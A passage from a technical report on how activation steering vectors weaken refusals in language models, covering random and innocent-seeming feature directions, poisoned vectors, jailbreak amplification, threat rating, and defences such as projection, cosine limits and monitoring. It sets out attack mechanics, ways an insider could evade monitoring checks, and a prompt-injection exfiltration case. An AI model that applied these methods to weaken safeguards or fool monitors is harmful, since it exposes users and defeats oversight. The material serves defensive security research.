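Some vectors made the models safer, including one for coordinating with other AI systems. Whether a vector helped or harmed safety depended mostly on its angle to the refusal direction. In five of the six models, the cosine of that angle explained at least 85% of the variation in how much the vectors changed the jailbreak's success rate. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the fitted line implies that a vector with a cosine of −0.1 raises the success rate by about 18 percentage points more per unit of strength than a vector at a right angle to the refusal direction.

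The smallest model showed no such relationship. The cosine might also predict the effect of new vectors less well, because the published statistics imply only about nine vectors per model and come from the jailbreak with the clearest pattern.

To test whether the overlap causes the effect, Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from each vector before adding it. In the five larger models, this typically reduced the effect by only 15% to 25%. They suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, and that later layers may rebuild some of the removed component. The same step undid most of the harm from the poisoned vectors of Aidakhmetov and colleagues, whose attack searched for vectors that pointed away from refusal.

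The self-awareness vector also made the Qwen models less likely to refuse harmless requests, so an operator that tracked only unnecessary refusals could easily mistake the damage for an improvement.

### Random directions and innocent features

Overlap with refusal may not be the whole explanation, so a company might not be able to rely on measuring a vector's angle and rejecting it if it points the wrong way. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random directions to the hidden states of several open-weight models and raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request.

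The main test used 1,000 random directions and the 100 JailbreakBench requests. The researchers chose steering strengths that did little damage to the models' general ability. On average, steering in a random direction produced harmful answers to 4.6% of requests on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 3.8% on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Another language model judged the answers and counted incoherent ones as safe. People checked 100 of the answers it had marked as harmful and agreed on 94.

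They also tested 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder that Goodfire had published for the same Llama model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks hidden states down into recognisable concepts. The features also averaged 4.6%. In a smaller test with one request, the features did 1 to 4 points worse than random directions, but the larger test doesn't show that features are generally more dangerous.

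Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that 817 of the 1,000 features produced a harmful answer to at least one request. This is less surprising than it sounds, because each feature was tried 100 times. If every attempt had an independent 4.6% chance of success, about 99% of features would have succeeded at least once. The paper's text reports that 353 features worked on five or more requests, but a figure caption gives 668.

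More worryingly, the most effective features had innocent meanings, such as "brand identity" or "providing a list of options". The most effective one worked on 35 of the 100 requests. A feature that worked on one kind of harmful request often failed on others, so a company can't show that a feature is safe by testing it on a few examples.

The researchers then used the "brand identity" feature through Goodfire's own steering service, with its default settings, and published harmful answers to five requests. These are selected examples, so they don't give a success rate, but they show a gap in Goodfire's precautions, because removing features associated with dangerous content would not have removed the "brand identity" feature.

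A customer of such a service could also exploit the weakness deliberately. Korznikov and colleagues averaged 20 random directions that had each made the model comply with one harmful request. The averaged direction made the 70-billion-parameter Llama model comply with 50.4% of the other requests, about twice the rate for a single random direction. It did worse than random directions on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

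#### Do the two explanations conflict?

Korznikov and colleagues compared the 30 most harmful features with the refusal direction and found an average cosine similarity of 0.027. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, random directions typically have cosines within about 0.016 of zero, so the overlap is very small. They conclude that the features disrupt refusal in a more complicated way than by acting directly on the refusal direction.

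That seems to contradict Li and colleagues, but both results could be right for the vectors tested. Li and colleagues computed theirs from contrasting texts about behaviour, which can easily differ in how willing the model is to answer. Random directions have no such link to refusal, but Korznikov and colleagues added large ones. On Llama, the added vector was 75% as long as a typical hidden state. A vector that large could disrupt processing in later layers even if it were at a right angle to the refusal direction. Something other than refusal must also have contributed in Li and colleagues' experiments, because removing the refusal component undid only a small part of the effect.

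### Vectors a company might actually use

Xiong and colleagues tested two vectors that companies would be more likely to use than a random direction or one that steers towards self-awareness. They used 7- and 8-billion-parameter Llama and Gemma models. The first vector was meant to stop the models refusing reasonable requests. They computed it from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusal and a willing reply. The second made the models answer in JSON, a structured format that other software can read. They computed it by comparing prompts with and without a request for JSON.

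Both vectors worked as intended. The compliance vector reduced Gemma's refusal rate on harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of Gemma's outputs that were valid JSON from 69% to 81%.

The steering vectors also weakened refusals of harmful requests. On HarmBench, a set of 400 such requests, the compliance vector raised Llama 3's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%. This isn't very surprising, because the vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed, even though it was built only from harmless instructions. The JSON vector provides better evidence of an accidental effect. It raised Llama 2's rate from 0% to 11.5%.

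Jailbreaks also worked better on the steered model. One automated attack, which rewrites a request using several persuasive techniques, succeeded against the unsteered Llama 2 model 77% of the time. It succeeded 95% of the time with the compliance vector and about 89% with the JSON vector. The evidence from two other attacks is weaker because those tests used only 50 requests. The JSON vector raised one attack's success rate from 10% to 14%, a difference of two requests.

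The size of the JSON effect also depends on the judge. On another set of harmful requests, the JSON vector cut Gemma's refusal rate from 85% to 70% according to one judge and from 90% to 85% according to another. The judges differed even more on the unsteered Llama 3 model, whose refusal rate was 25% according to one and 86% according to the other.

Xiong and colleagues think the first few words of the response matter most, because a model that has begun a JSON object usually fills it in instead of refusing. Their measurements fit this explanation, since steering changed the probabilities most for the first few tokens.

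Xiong and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. They plotted Llama 3's hidden states on a two-dimensional map and found that the compliance vector moved about 61% of harmful requests to the harmless side, while the JSON vector moved 58%. But according to the second judge, the compliance vector cut the model's refusal rate from 86% to 30%, while the JSON vector cut it only to 83%. The map therefore doesn't predict how the model behaves, and Xiong and colleagues describe it as illustrative.

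### Side effects beyond refusal

Steering can also change behaviours unrelated to harmful requests. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark to measure this. They used five methods to steer three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias. They then measured the effects on other behaviours, using 18 datasets in total.

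Steering to reduce hallucination moved the models' political answers by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. Suppressing refusal reduced scores on a test of everyday moral judgement by up to 26%. The largest declines, up to 76%, were in social behaviours such as sycophancy and favouring particular brands.

The benchmark's overall score for side effects is

√(average of (steered score − original score)²),

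where the average covers all the behaviours that the researchers weren't trying to change. Squaring removes the sign, so a model that became 10 points more truthful and 10 points more sycophantic would get the same score as one that got 10 points worse at both. An operator needs the separate results to know whether the model became less safe.

The benchmark also shows why tests on harmless requests aren't enough. By default, Siu and colleagues reject any steering setting that changes the model's output too much on a set of harmless instructions. Even with that filter, two methods for suppressing refusal closed more than half the gap between the original attack success rate and 100% on the Llama and Qwen models.

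### Why the results differ

The table compares the main results without jailbreaks. The studies used different requests and judges, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Vector | Model | Harmful answers, without → with steering | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters | 4% → 42% | Li and colleagues |
| Compliance | Llama 3, 8 billion | 2% → 38.5% | Xiong and colleagues |
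| JSON format | Llama 2, 7 billion | 0% → 11.5% | Xiong and colleagues |
| Random direction, average | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0% → 4.6% | Korznikov and colleagues |
| Innocent feature, average | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0% → 4.6% | Korznikov and colleagues |

Aidakhmetov and colleagues used clean formatting vectors as the baseline for measuring the poison, so any harm the clean vectors did is hidden in that baseline. They describe a clean vector as one that changes the format without disturbing safety behaviour, and most of theirs rarely led to harmful answers, which seems more reassuring. But the rate for their clean bold vector on Llama 3.1, about 5%, was close to the average for a random direction on the same model. They treat a rate like this as normal, although another study treats it as a safety failure.

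Some of the remaining difference comes from what each vector is meant to do. A compliance vector acts directly on refusal, while a vector for bold text or Spanish mostly affects other behavior.

Strength is harder to compare because the studies define it differently. Li and colleagues multiplied the original difference between two sets of texts by up to 1.5, while Korznikov and colleagues set the strength as a fraction of the hidden state's length. A strength of 1 could therefore change the hidden state much more in one study than in the other.

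The effect also depends on the model, as Qwen and Llama responded differently to the same jailbreak. Li and colleagues argue that larger models are more sensitive to a vector's overlap with refusal. However, their 32-billion-parameter model changed less than their 14-billion-parameter model under that jailbreak, and their evidence on size comes from a single model family.

The choice of test requests can also hide the problem. Steering in random directions made Llama answer 13% of requests about fraud and deception but only 0.1% of those about sexual content. A company that tested its bold vector only on sexual content could conclude that the vector was safe.

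### Reducing the side effects

Xiong and colleagues tried including safety in the compliance vector from the start, building it from 50 harmless instructions paired with willing replies and 50 harmful ones paired with refusals. On Llama 3, harmful answers fell from 36% with the ordinary compliance vector to 5%, close to the unsteered model's 4%. Under the automated jailbreak, they fell from 93% to 76%, compared with 73% without steering. The new vector also kept some of the benefit, with the model refusing 1% of harmless requests instead of 2%. The result is promising, but it comes from one model, which had very few unnecessary refusals to fix.

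Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, changed how the software applies a vector. Their method fixes how closely the steered state must point in the wanted direction, then looks for the state that disturbs everything else least. If h is the original state and x is the steered one, it minimises

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h),

where Σ is a table of weights that makes some changes cost more than others. Suppose two possible changes make text equally bold. One moves refusal by 0.5 and tone by 0.1, and the other moves refusal by 0.1 and tone by 0.5. With equal weights, both cost 0.26. If refusal counts four times as much, the first costs 1.01 and the second costs 0.29, so the method chooses the second.

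In practice, Nguyen and colleagues calculate the weights from the hidden states that a model produces on general text. This protects directions the model uses heavily, which may not include refusal. They report up to 20% better accuracy than plain addition at the same level of steering success. But they measure accuracy on general benchmarks and steering success as an attack success rate, so the experiments show that the method can weaken refusals while keeping the model capable, which would also suit an attacker. An operator could give refusal a high weight, as the formula allows, but would have to test whether this preserved refusal.

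### The operator's weakness and the user's attack

In this case, one person weakens the model and another exploits it, and the two may not know of each other. The engineer at the example service uses the vector to get bold text. A chat user who wants a prohibited answer and knows nothing about the vector finds that a familiar jailbreak now works. The user needs no access to hidden states, and Xiong and colleagues assumed this kind of attacker in their experiments.

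Even a small weakness helps a user who keeps trying. If the vector raised the chance of success per attempt from 1% to 5%, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts would rise from about 10% to 40%.

A company whose threat list mentions only malicious vectors would miss this. It would check who supplied the file and whether anybody had altered it, and the engineer's vector would pass both checks. If the company then reran the jailbreak on a clean copy of the model, the harmful answer would probably disappear, and investigators relying on the same list might waste time looking for a saboteur.

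Promptfoo's public vulnerability database covers the problem in an entry titled *Safety Steering Amplifies Jailbreaks*, which applies to models whose operators steer them to reduce refusals or hallucinations. The entry is based on one research paper and includes a warning that nobody has independently verified the findings.

The example service's threat model entry should list the chat user as the attacker, the user's message as the entry point and the service's own steering vector as the weakness. It should also name the engineer who maintains the vector, because blocking one abusive user would leave the model just as vulnerable to the next one.

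## Rating the threats

The example service faces more threats than its staff can deal with at once. Most of the research reports an attack success rate, but that isn't enough to rank the threats. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define risk as a combination of likelihood, exposure and impact. A success rate is the share of attempts that work once the attacker has the necessary access, so it covers only part of the likelihood.

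### What a success rate leaves out

This company should rank the JSON vector tested by Xiong and colleagues above the cache attack by Zhang and colleagues. A formatting vector affects every request from the day the engineer installs it, while the cache attack works only if the server reuses stored results for passages in the middle of a prompt. Ranking threats by their highest published rate would reverse this order, with the cache attack near the top at about 90% and the JSON vector near the bottom at 11.5%.

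The expected number of extra harmful answers per day is roughly

q × N × (r₁ − r₀),

where q is the chance that the attacker gets the necessary access, N is the number of harmful requests per day, r₁ is the rate of harmful answers with the attack and r₀ is the rate without it. Experiments measure r₁ and, if the researchers are careful, r₀. They effectively set q to 1, because the researchers give themselves the access.

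The rate r₁ can also vary for the same attack. Chouldechova and colleagues treat it as an estimate that depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the test requests represent and the conditions the attacker works under. Comparing rates that differ in these respects is like comparing three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another. Their paper covers only prompt attacks, but the problem is worse for steering because few attackers can write to hidden states on someone else's server.

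Researchers also combine the results of repeated attempts in different ways. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes the average success rate over N attempts from the share of harmful goals for which at least one of the N attempts succeeds. The average is better for estimating how many harmful answers ordinary traffic will produce. The share, which rises with N, is better for estimating the risk from a determined user who needs only one success.

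The choice of judge can matter even more, and a company can't assume that different judges will agree. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), the same automated text attack had a success rate of 6% with a Qwen model as the judge and 88% with a Gemma model. The judge also guided the attack while it was running, so the two figures reflect different attack runs as well as different marking. By contrast, *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) reports very similar rates when GPT-4 and a small Mistral model judged answers to a standard set of harmful requests.

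A low rate may also mean only that nobody adapted the attack to the defence, as the tests by Nasr and colleagues showed.

### The formatting vector in numbers

In bold-text tests by Aidakhmetov and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers to about 5% of harmful requests with a clean vector and 49% with a poisoned one. At those rates, the example service's 50 daily harmful requests would lead to about 2.5 harmful answers a day with the clean vector and 24.5 with the poisoned one, an increase of 22.

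The company gets those 22 only if its vector is poisoned. If the chance of that is 1%, the expected excess is 0.22 a day. The table shows how the expected excess changes with this chance.

| Chance that the vector is poisoned | Expected extra harmful answers per day | Per 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.022 | 0.66 |
| 1% | 0.22 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 66 |
| 50% | 11 | 330 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the vectors on a hub are poisoned, somebody would have to test about 300 chosen at random and find none poisoned. A company doesn't choose its vectors at random, so its own risk could still differ from the hub's average.

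The expected value also averages two very different outcomes. With a 1% chance of poisoning, the company will probably get no extra harmful answers, but if poisoning occurs, it will get about 660 a month until somebody notices.

The clean vector may be a bigger problem than the risk of poisoning. Korznikov and colleagues found that the same Llama model answered none of their harmful requests without steering. If that were also true at the example service, a clean vector would add 2.5 harmful answers a day. The risk of poisoning would add more than that only if the chance of poisoning were above about 11% (2.5 divided by 22). This comparison is rough because the two studies used different requests and the 5% rate represents only about five answers.

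#### Sampling error and real traffic

Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests. The standard error of a 49% rate on 100 requests is

√(0.49 × 0.51 / 100) ≈ 0.05,

so the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. For the example service, that means between about 20 and 29 harmful answers a day. The paper gives a smaller margin of 4 points, but that is the variation between three runs of the attack, and it doesn't show how much the rate would change with different requests.

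Small tests can also make a defence look better than it is. In *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems*, Karagjaur (2025) tried 100 jailbreak prompts on the open-weight model Mistral Small 3.1. Outputs were harmful 78% of the time without an official safety measure and 70% of the time with it. If these were two separate samples of 100, the margin of error on the difference would be about 12 points, so the improvement could be due to chance. Comparing the two results for each prompt would give a clearer answer.

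For the poisoned vector, though, sampling error matters much less than uncertainty about the chance of poisoning. The expected excess would be about a quarter higher if the true rate were 59% instead of 49%, but ten times as high if the chance of poisoning were 10% instead of 1%. Testing more requests would make the 49% more precise but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about the chance of poisoning.

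The test requests may also differ from what customers send. Suppose a poisoned vector works on 80% of requests about fraud and 18% of requests for sexual content. A test with equal numbers of each would give a success rate of 49%. If the service received 50 harmful requests a day, 40 for sexual content and 10 about fraud, the assistant would give about 15 harmful answers a day. With those proportions reversed, it would give about 34. The number of harmful requests could also rise, since people who discover that the assistant answers them may send more.

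### Published scoring methods

Security teams often rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) sets out the formulas for version 3.1. For a flaw that affects only one component, the impact part of the score is

6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)),

where C, I and A are the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each can be none (0), low (0.22) or high (0.56). An attack that has a high effect on integrity and no other effects gets 3.6. If the assessor decides that it also slightly affects confidentiality and availability, it gets 4.7. The formula has no place for a success rate, so a vector that works on 10% of harmful requests could get the same impact score as one that works on 90%.

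Critics have found other problems. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* notes that organisations can interpret the criteria differently and give the same flaw different scores. *The Human Vulnerabilities & Exploits (HVE) Framework* (2026) cites criticism that CVSS measures a flaw's inherent severity rather than the risk to a particular organisation. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes its own method of rating AI risks, objects that CVSS has no adjustments specific to AI and does not account for the system's life cycle.

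*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) uses CVSS 3.1 because security teams already do, but acknowledges that CVSS has no built-in way to represent inflated computing bills, agents stuck in loops of tool calls or problems caused by customers sharing a server. These are among the threats that the example service faces and ordinary software doesn't.

The choice of rating method can also change a threat's severity level. *LLM in the Middle* rated the same threats with CVSS and with OWASP's general risk-rating method. Six were critical under OWASP's method, and none were under CVSS. Many threats also received the same severity level, which doesn't help a team decide which to address first.

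#### A score for AI agents

OWASP published version 0.8 of AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents, in March 2026. It starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to ten features of the agent, such as autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory. Each feature gets 0, 0.5 or 1. If B is the CVSS score and F is the sum of the ten features, the result is

(B + (10 − B) × (F / 10) × T) × M.

T depends on whether anyone has exploited the flaw. It is 1.00 for attacks in the wild, 0.97 for a working demonstration and 0.50 if no exploit is known. M ranges from 1.00 for weak protection to 0.67 for strong protection.

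Suppose the poisoned vector has a CVSS score of 6.0, an assumed figure. The example service's assistant might get 0.5 each for using natural language, varying its answers, keeping incomplete logs and remembering the current session, and 0 for everything else, so F is 2. Aidakhmetov and colleagues demonstrated the attack, so T is 0.97. With weak protection, the score is

6 + 4 × 0.2 × 0.97 ≈ 6.8.

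If no exploit were known, the score would be 6.4. If attackers were using poisoned vectors against real services, it would still be 6.8. All three scores are in the medium band, even though evidence of real attacks should make the company consider poisoning much more likely. Strong protection would lower the score to 4.5, which is also medium.

OWASP sets T almost as high for a demonstration as for real attacks, partly because many attacks on agents are plain text that anyone can reuse. That argument is weaker for a poisoned vector, because the attacker must run a computer search on the right model to find one, and a victim must install the file.

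The scoring also underrates the risk from tools, because an agent with read-only tools gets 0. The *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas*, from the security company Intrinsec, describes Noma Security's finding that hidden instructions in a shared document could make Google's Gemini Enterprise search for confidential data. The data then left the company in the web address of an image in the answer. An assistant that can only fetch web pages might similarly leak a conversation by putting the text in an address it requests.

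OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores or use decimals to rank threats within a band, because a one-point difference doesn't mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. The warning is sensible, but it means the scores can't be used to order the example service's medium threats. OWASP also calls the 0.67 provisional. It is working on decision trees to use alongside the scores, and these may suit a small company better.

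### Threats with no known incidents

Nobody has reported a real case of a poisoned formatting vector, but these vectors are hard to notice, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that attackers aren't using them. If there had been five cases, each with a 10% chance of being noticed and reported, there would still be a 59% chance of hearing about none of them. The company could reasonably drop the threat from its list for lack of reports if a real case would probably have come to light.

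Incident counts can be a poor measure of risk, and prompt injection is an example. It came first again in OWASP's 2026 list of ten leading risks, although it wouldn't have made the list on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says fewer successful attacks reach public databases because companies work hard to stop them. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if the attack were rare. The better reason to take prompt injection seriously is that testers keep succeeding with it.

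OWASP (2026) describes the new edition's research as grounded in thousands of real incidents. Cyber Security News reports that the team collected 7,714 incidents and could classify 6,639, but gave incident data only about 25% of the weight in the ranking and practitioners' votes about 75%. According to ReversingLabs, this was the first edition to use incident data in the ranking. Votes can reflect experience that never reaches a database, but also which threats get the most publicity.

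Intrinsec relied more heavily on counts. It collected 36 public incidents and research demonstrations and concluded that supply-chain attacks and tool abuse seemed to be the most important current risks, because each had six cases. Indirect prompt injection had five, so one more case would have produced a three-way tie. Including research demonstrations also raises the counts for attacks that researchers find interesting. Steering has no row in the summary table, but the poisoned vector could go under supply-chain compromise.

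It would also fit under supply-chain risks, which rank fourth in OWASP's list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The list's entry for "vector and embedding weaknesses" concerns document search, not steering vectors.

If attackers might be hiding an attack, a company should keep it on the list of threats and rank it by whether attackers could already get the access it requires, how many customers it would affect and how much it would cost to check for. That possibility alone doesn't justify a high priority, because it applies to every attack the company can imagine.

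### An order of priority for the example service

The table covers the case where the engineer has installed the bold-formatting vector from the public hub and nobody has tested the vector on harmful requests. The phases come from Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's eight stages.

The ratings for evidence and priority are judgements. Evidence is strong if several teams have shown that the attack works or if it has happened in real cases. It is moderate if the attack has worked in controlled tests that differ from this service in some important way, and limited if it has worked only under special conditions. High priority means dealing with the threat now, medium means scheduling the work, and low means reviewing the threat when the service changes.

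| Attack | Phase | Entry point | Access needed | Objective harmed | Evidence | Priority | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Prompting and inference | User's message | Ordinary account | Integrity | Strong | High | People send harmful requests every day |
| Jailbreak helped by a clean vector | Deployment and maintenance | User's message | Ordinary account | Integrity | Moderate | High | The vector affects every request |
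| Command hidden in a web page | Retrieval and memory | Web page | Control of a page the assistant fetches | Integrity, confidentiality | Strong | High | It can harm customers who did nothing unusual |
| Poisoned vector | Packaging and supply chain | Vector file | Account on a public hub | Integrity | Moderate | High until tested | It is probably unlikely, but a test is cheap |
| Code hidden in a vector file | Packaging and supply chain | Vector file | Account on a public hub | Confidentiality, integrity, availability, privacy | Moderate | High if the library can run code, otherwise low | The supplier could take over the server |
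| Altered chat template | Packaging and supply chain | Model download | Ability to publish a model file | Integrity, confidentiality | Strong | Medium | One review is enough until the next download |
| Unreviewed change by an insider | Deployment and maintenance | Serving software | Administrator's rights | Integrity | Moderate | Medium | Few people have access, but well-meaning staff can do this too |
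| Very expensive requests | Prompting and inference | User's message or web page | Ordinary account or control of a page | Availability | Moderate | Medium | The main harm is a larger bill |
| Sampling options that weaken refusals | Prompting and inference | Developer API | API key | Integrity | Moderate | Medium | The company can restrict the options |
| Poisoned shared cache | Prompting and inference | Shared cache | Ordinary account | Integrity | Moderate | Low | It needs a kind of cache reuse that the service is assumed not to use |
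| Flipped bits in memory | Deployment and maintenance | Shared hardware | A program on the same machine | Integrity, privacy | Limited | Low | It is hard to aim on a busy server |

The rating for the poisoned vector is the easiest to dispute. If the chance of poisoning is 1%, its expected harm is less than a tenth of the clean vector's, which would justify a medium rating. But the 1% is a guess, and one test on harmful requests, with and without the vector, covers both threats.

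Several ratings would change if the service changed. If the company let the assistant send emails, a command hidden in a web page could do much more damage and should rank first. If an engineer turned on position-independent cache reuse and shared the cache between customers to save money, the cache attack's rating would rise from low to high.

The table has no row for someone who downloads the same model and steers it at home, because the company can't do anything about that person. A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights would need that row, and might well rank it first.

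## Choosing and testing defences against steering

The example service could avoid these threats by not steering. If customers only need important terms in bold, an instruction in the system prompt may be enough, and an investigator can read it. If the company still wants the vector, it should start with the easy checks that happen before the file reaches the server.

### Before the file reaches the server

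The company first has to decide who can turn on a steering vector. It can require a second person to approve the change and have the serving software load only files whose hashes are on an approved list. These controls would stop a well-meaning engineer from adding a vector without review. They probably wouldn't stop the poisoned bold-formatting vector, because the engineer would submit it in good faith and the reviewer would see only 4,096 numbers. They also wouldn't stop an administrator who can edit the list, or the owner of the hardware. If the company lets developers steer the model, it should cap the steering strength and test the model's refusals at both ends of the permitted range.

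Next, the company should refuse files that can run code when the software opens them, which rules out pickle. Checking the file's extension isn't enough, because the audit by Yan and colleagues includes a GGUF and JSON library that can run code. A safer loader accepts only numbers and rejects a file with too many or too few of them, but it would still accept a poisoned list of the right length.

The company should also verify the file's signature or hash, though neither helps when the publisher is the attacker. Recomputing the vector from the publisher's texts, as users do in the scenario Aidakhmetov and colleagues imagine, is a stronger check. If a publisher computed a formatting vector and then added a component that suppresses refusals, the recomputed vector wouldn't match the published one, but the check would miss an attack hidden in the texts.

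The Claude model that flagged only 17 of the 960 poisoned texts did flag all 128 harmful requests in a control group. It flagged none of the 128 harmless requests or 320 clean texts.

Even those 17 were mostly caught by luck. Eleven were versions of one text about explaining a refrigerator to a 10-year-old, in which the search had replaced "refrigerator" with words such as "bartender". The auditor noticed an odd phrase about a child but could not see the change in the vector.

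The flag rate per text slightly understates how useful an audit could be, because a company accepts or rejects a whole collection. If texts were flagged independently, a collection of 40 poisoned texts would have about an even chance of containing at least one flagged text. The real chance is probably lower, because most of the flags came from one text, and the auditor flagged nothing in at least one of the eight combinations of model and behaviour. An attacker can also run the same audit first and remove whatever it flags.

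The company would be safer writing its own texts. Aidakhmetov and colleagues used only 20 pairs for each vector, so an employee could write enough pairs for a bold-formatting vector in an afternoon. The supplier would then have no influence over the vector. The company would still have to test it, because it could weaken refusals by accident.

### Testing behaviour

The poisoned vectors passed tests on harmless requests, which show whether a vector works, but a small test with harmful requests would have exposed the attack. The poisoned bold vector led to harmful answers on 49% of harmful requests, so the chance of getting no harmful answers to 20 independent harmful requests is less than one in 500,000. For the weakest poisoned vector in the study, which led to harmful answers on 20% of such requests, the chance is about 1%. Aidakhmetov and colleagues conclude that users must test shared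 vectors on adversarial inputs.

The company needs more requests to find the smaller, accidental effects of a clean vector. It should also try a few known jailbreaks, because some vectors do little harm until a user combines them with a jailbreak. It should run the same test on every direction it adds, including those it makes itself and those taken from sparse autoencoders. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also treats these autoencoders as a security risk.

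A refusal test can still miss an attack with a different goal, even if the attack does nothing to strengthen refusals. Yan and colleagues also tried their brand-promoting plugin without its refusal vector. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of answers that mentioned the chosen brand rose to between 71% and 89%, depending on the brand, while the model refused 96% of harmful requests, the same share as without the plugin. On the smallest Llama model, however, the Coca-Cola version cut refusals from 74% to 28%, which a refusal test would have caught. The company therefore also has to test the model on subjects where a supplier could profit from biased answers, starting with product recommendations.

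No test can cover every subject, but a fixed vector affects every request, including those in the test. A plugin that runs code can turn its steering off during testing, which is another reason to accept only numerical vectors.

### Removing the refusal component

If the company has an estimate of the refusal direction, it can remove that direction from an untrusted vector before using it. This is called projection, and it is the calculation that Arditi and colleagues applied to hidden states. For a vector v and a refusal direction r of length one, the new vector is

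v − (v · r) r.

In the two-number example, r is (1, 0) and the poisoned vector is (−0.5, 0.87), so v · r is −0.5 and the new vector is

(−0.5, 0.87) − (−0.5) × (1, 0) = (0, 0.87).

At strength 3, the harmful request with the state (1, 1) becomes

(1, 1) + 3 × (0, 0.87) ≈ (1, 3.6).

The first number is still positive, so the model refuses, and the formatting still works.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested projection on eight combinations. It cut the rate of harmful answers by 9 to 51 percentage points and, on average, closed about 82% of the gap between the poisoned and clean vectors. In three combinations, the rate fell to the clean vector's rate or lower. The advertised behaviour changed by at most 9 points. If projection closed the same share of the gap in the example service, the 22 extra harmful answers a day from a poisoned bold vector would fall to about four.

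These results may somewhat overstate how well the defence works, because the researchers appear to have removed the same estimate of the refusal direction that the attack targeted. A company would estimate the direction from its own harmful and harmless requests, and any difference between its estimate and the attacker's would leave part of the attack in place.

#### Limiting the cosine

The company can also reject any vector whose cosine similarity to the direction that suppresses refusals exceeds a limit. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested this against an attacker who knew the limit and searched for the best poisoned texts within it, but only for the lowercase vector on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With the limit set at 0.10, the model gave harmful answers to 5.7% of requests under the poisoned vector, compared with 4.3% under the clean vector and 55% under the attack without a limit.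 The attacker therefore achieved only about 3% of the increase possible without the limit.

A limit of 0.10 looks reasonable for the formatting and language vectors in that study, because their clean versions all stayed within it. The results for looser limits are less useful. When the researchers allowed a cosine of up to 0.30, the search reached only 0.21, so they never tested a vector at 0.30. The rate of harmful answers in that test was only 8.3%, but in the main experiments at least one poisoned vector with an average cosine of 0.22 raised the rate by 19 points or more. The safe amount of overlap evidently depends on the model, the vector and the steering strength.

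Even an overlap limit of 0.10 may be too high when users try jailbreaks, because Li and colleagues' results imply an 18-point effect at that overlap on one Qwen model.

#### What projection leaves behind

Projection removes one direction and leaves everything else in the vector. Suppose a hidden state has a third number that represents favouring a brand, and the vector v is (0, 0.87, 0.5). The refusal direction r is now (1, 0, 0), so v · r is zero. The vector passes any cosine limit, projection doesn't change it, and the model still promotes the brand. Aidakhmetov and colleagues targeted only refusal, so their 82% figure doesn't cover attacks on other behaviours.

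Removing the refusal component can also be counterproductive. The useful part of Yan and colleagues' plugin is essentially the refusal direction, so projecting it out would remove most of the advertised safety benefit and leave the brand vector in place.

Projection is also much weaker against accidental harm, as Li and colleagues found with their ordinary vectors. Projecting out a single direction removes most of the effect of a vector that an attacker aimed at that direction, but not of one that disturbs refusal in several ways. The company should therefore repeat its behaviour tests after projection instead of assuming that the new vector is safe.

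### Monitoring the running model

Checks at installation can't detect a vector that somebody adds later. To catch one, the company could send the live system 20 harmful test requests every day and count how many it answers. At the rates in the poisoning study, it would expect about one harmful answer a day with the clean bold vector and about ten with the poisoned one. That difference is a much clearer signal than the overall refusal rate. An insider could evade this test by steering only one customer's requests, or by recognising the test requests.

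The serving software could also compare the hidden state before and after the steering step. If the company approved the vector v at strength α, the difference should be exactly αv. This check would reveal a second vector added at the same step, but the company would need to repeat it at other layers. Someone who controls the software could also switch the check off.

Yan and colleagues claim to have a more general runtime defence, called Scrubbing. According to their abstract, it suppresses abnormal changes to hidden states and cuts the attack success rate by 80%. The body of the paper gives almost no support for this. It includes detailed equations for the attack but none for the defence, and it doesn't describe how the defence recognises an abnormal change. They say they will address four research questions in the evaluation but list only three, none of which concerns the defence. No table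 or experiment reports the attack success rate with Scrubbing switched on.

Even the 80% figure is ambiguous. If Scrubbing cut the plugin's 97.8% success rate for Coca-Cola by 80%, the rate would be 19.6%, which is below the 26.7% without any plugin. If it removed 80% of the increase from the plugin, the rate would be about 41%. The paper also doesn't report how often Scrubbing interferes with harmless steering. A company can't build or assess the defence from this description, so it shouldn't rely on Scrubbing.

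### Can a model detect that it is being steered?

The model itself could also serve as a monitor. In a typical experiment, researchers add a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the model's hidden states and ask it whether it detects an injected thought. The detection rate is the share of steered trials in which the model answers yes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unsteered trials in which it does.

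In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open-weight models (7 to 70 billion parameters) to answer this question. They trained the models on vectors for 500 concepts, mixed with unsteered examples, random vectors and prompts that named the wrong concept, then tested them on 121 new concepts.

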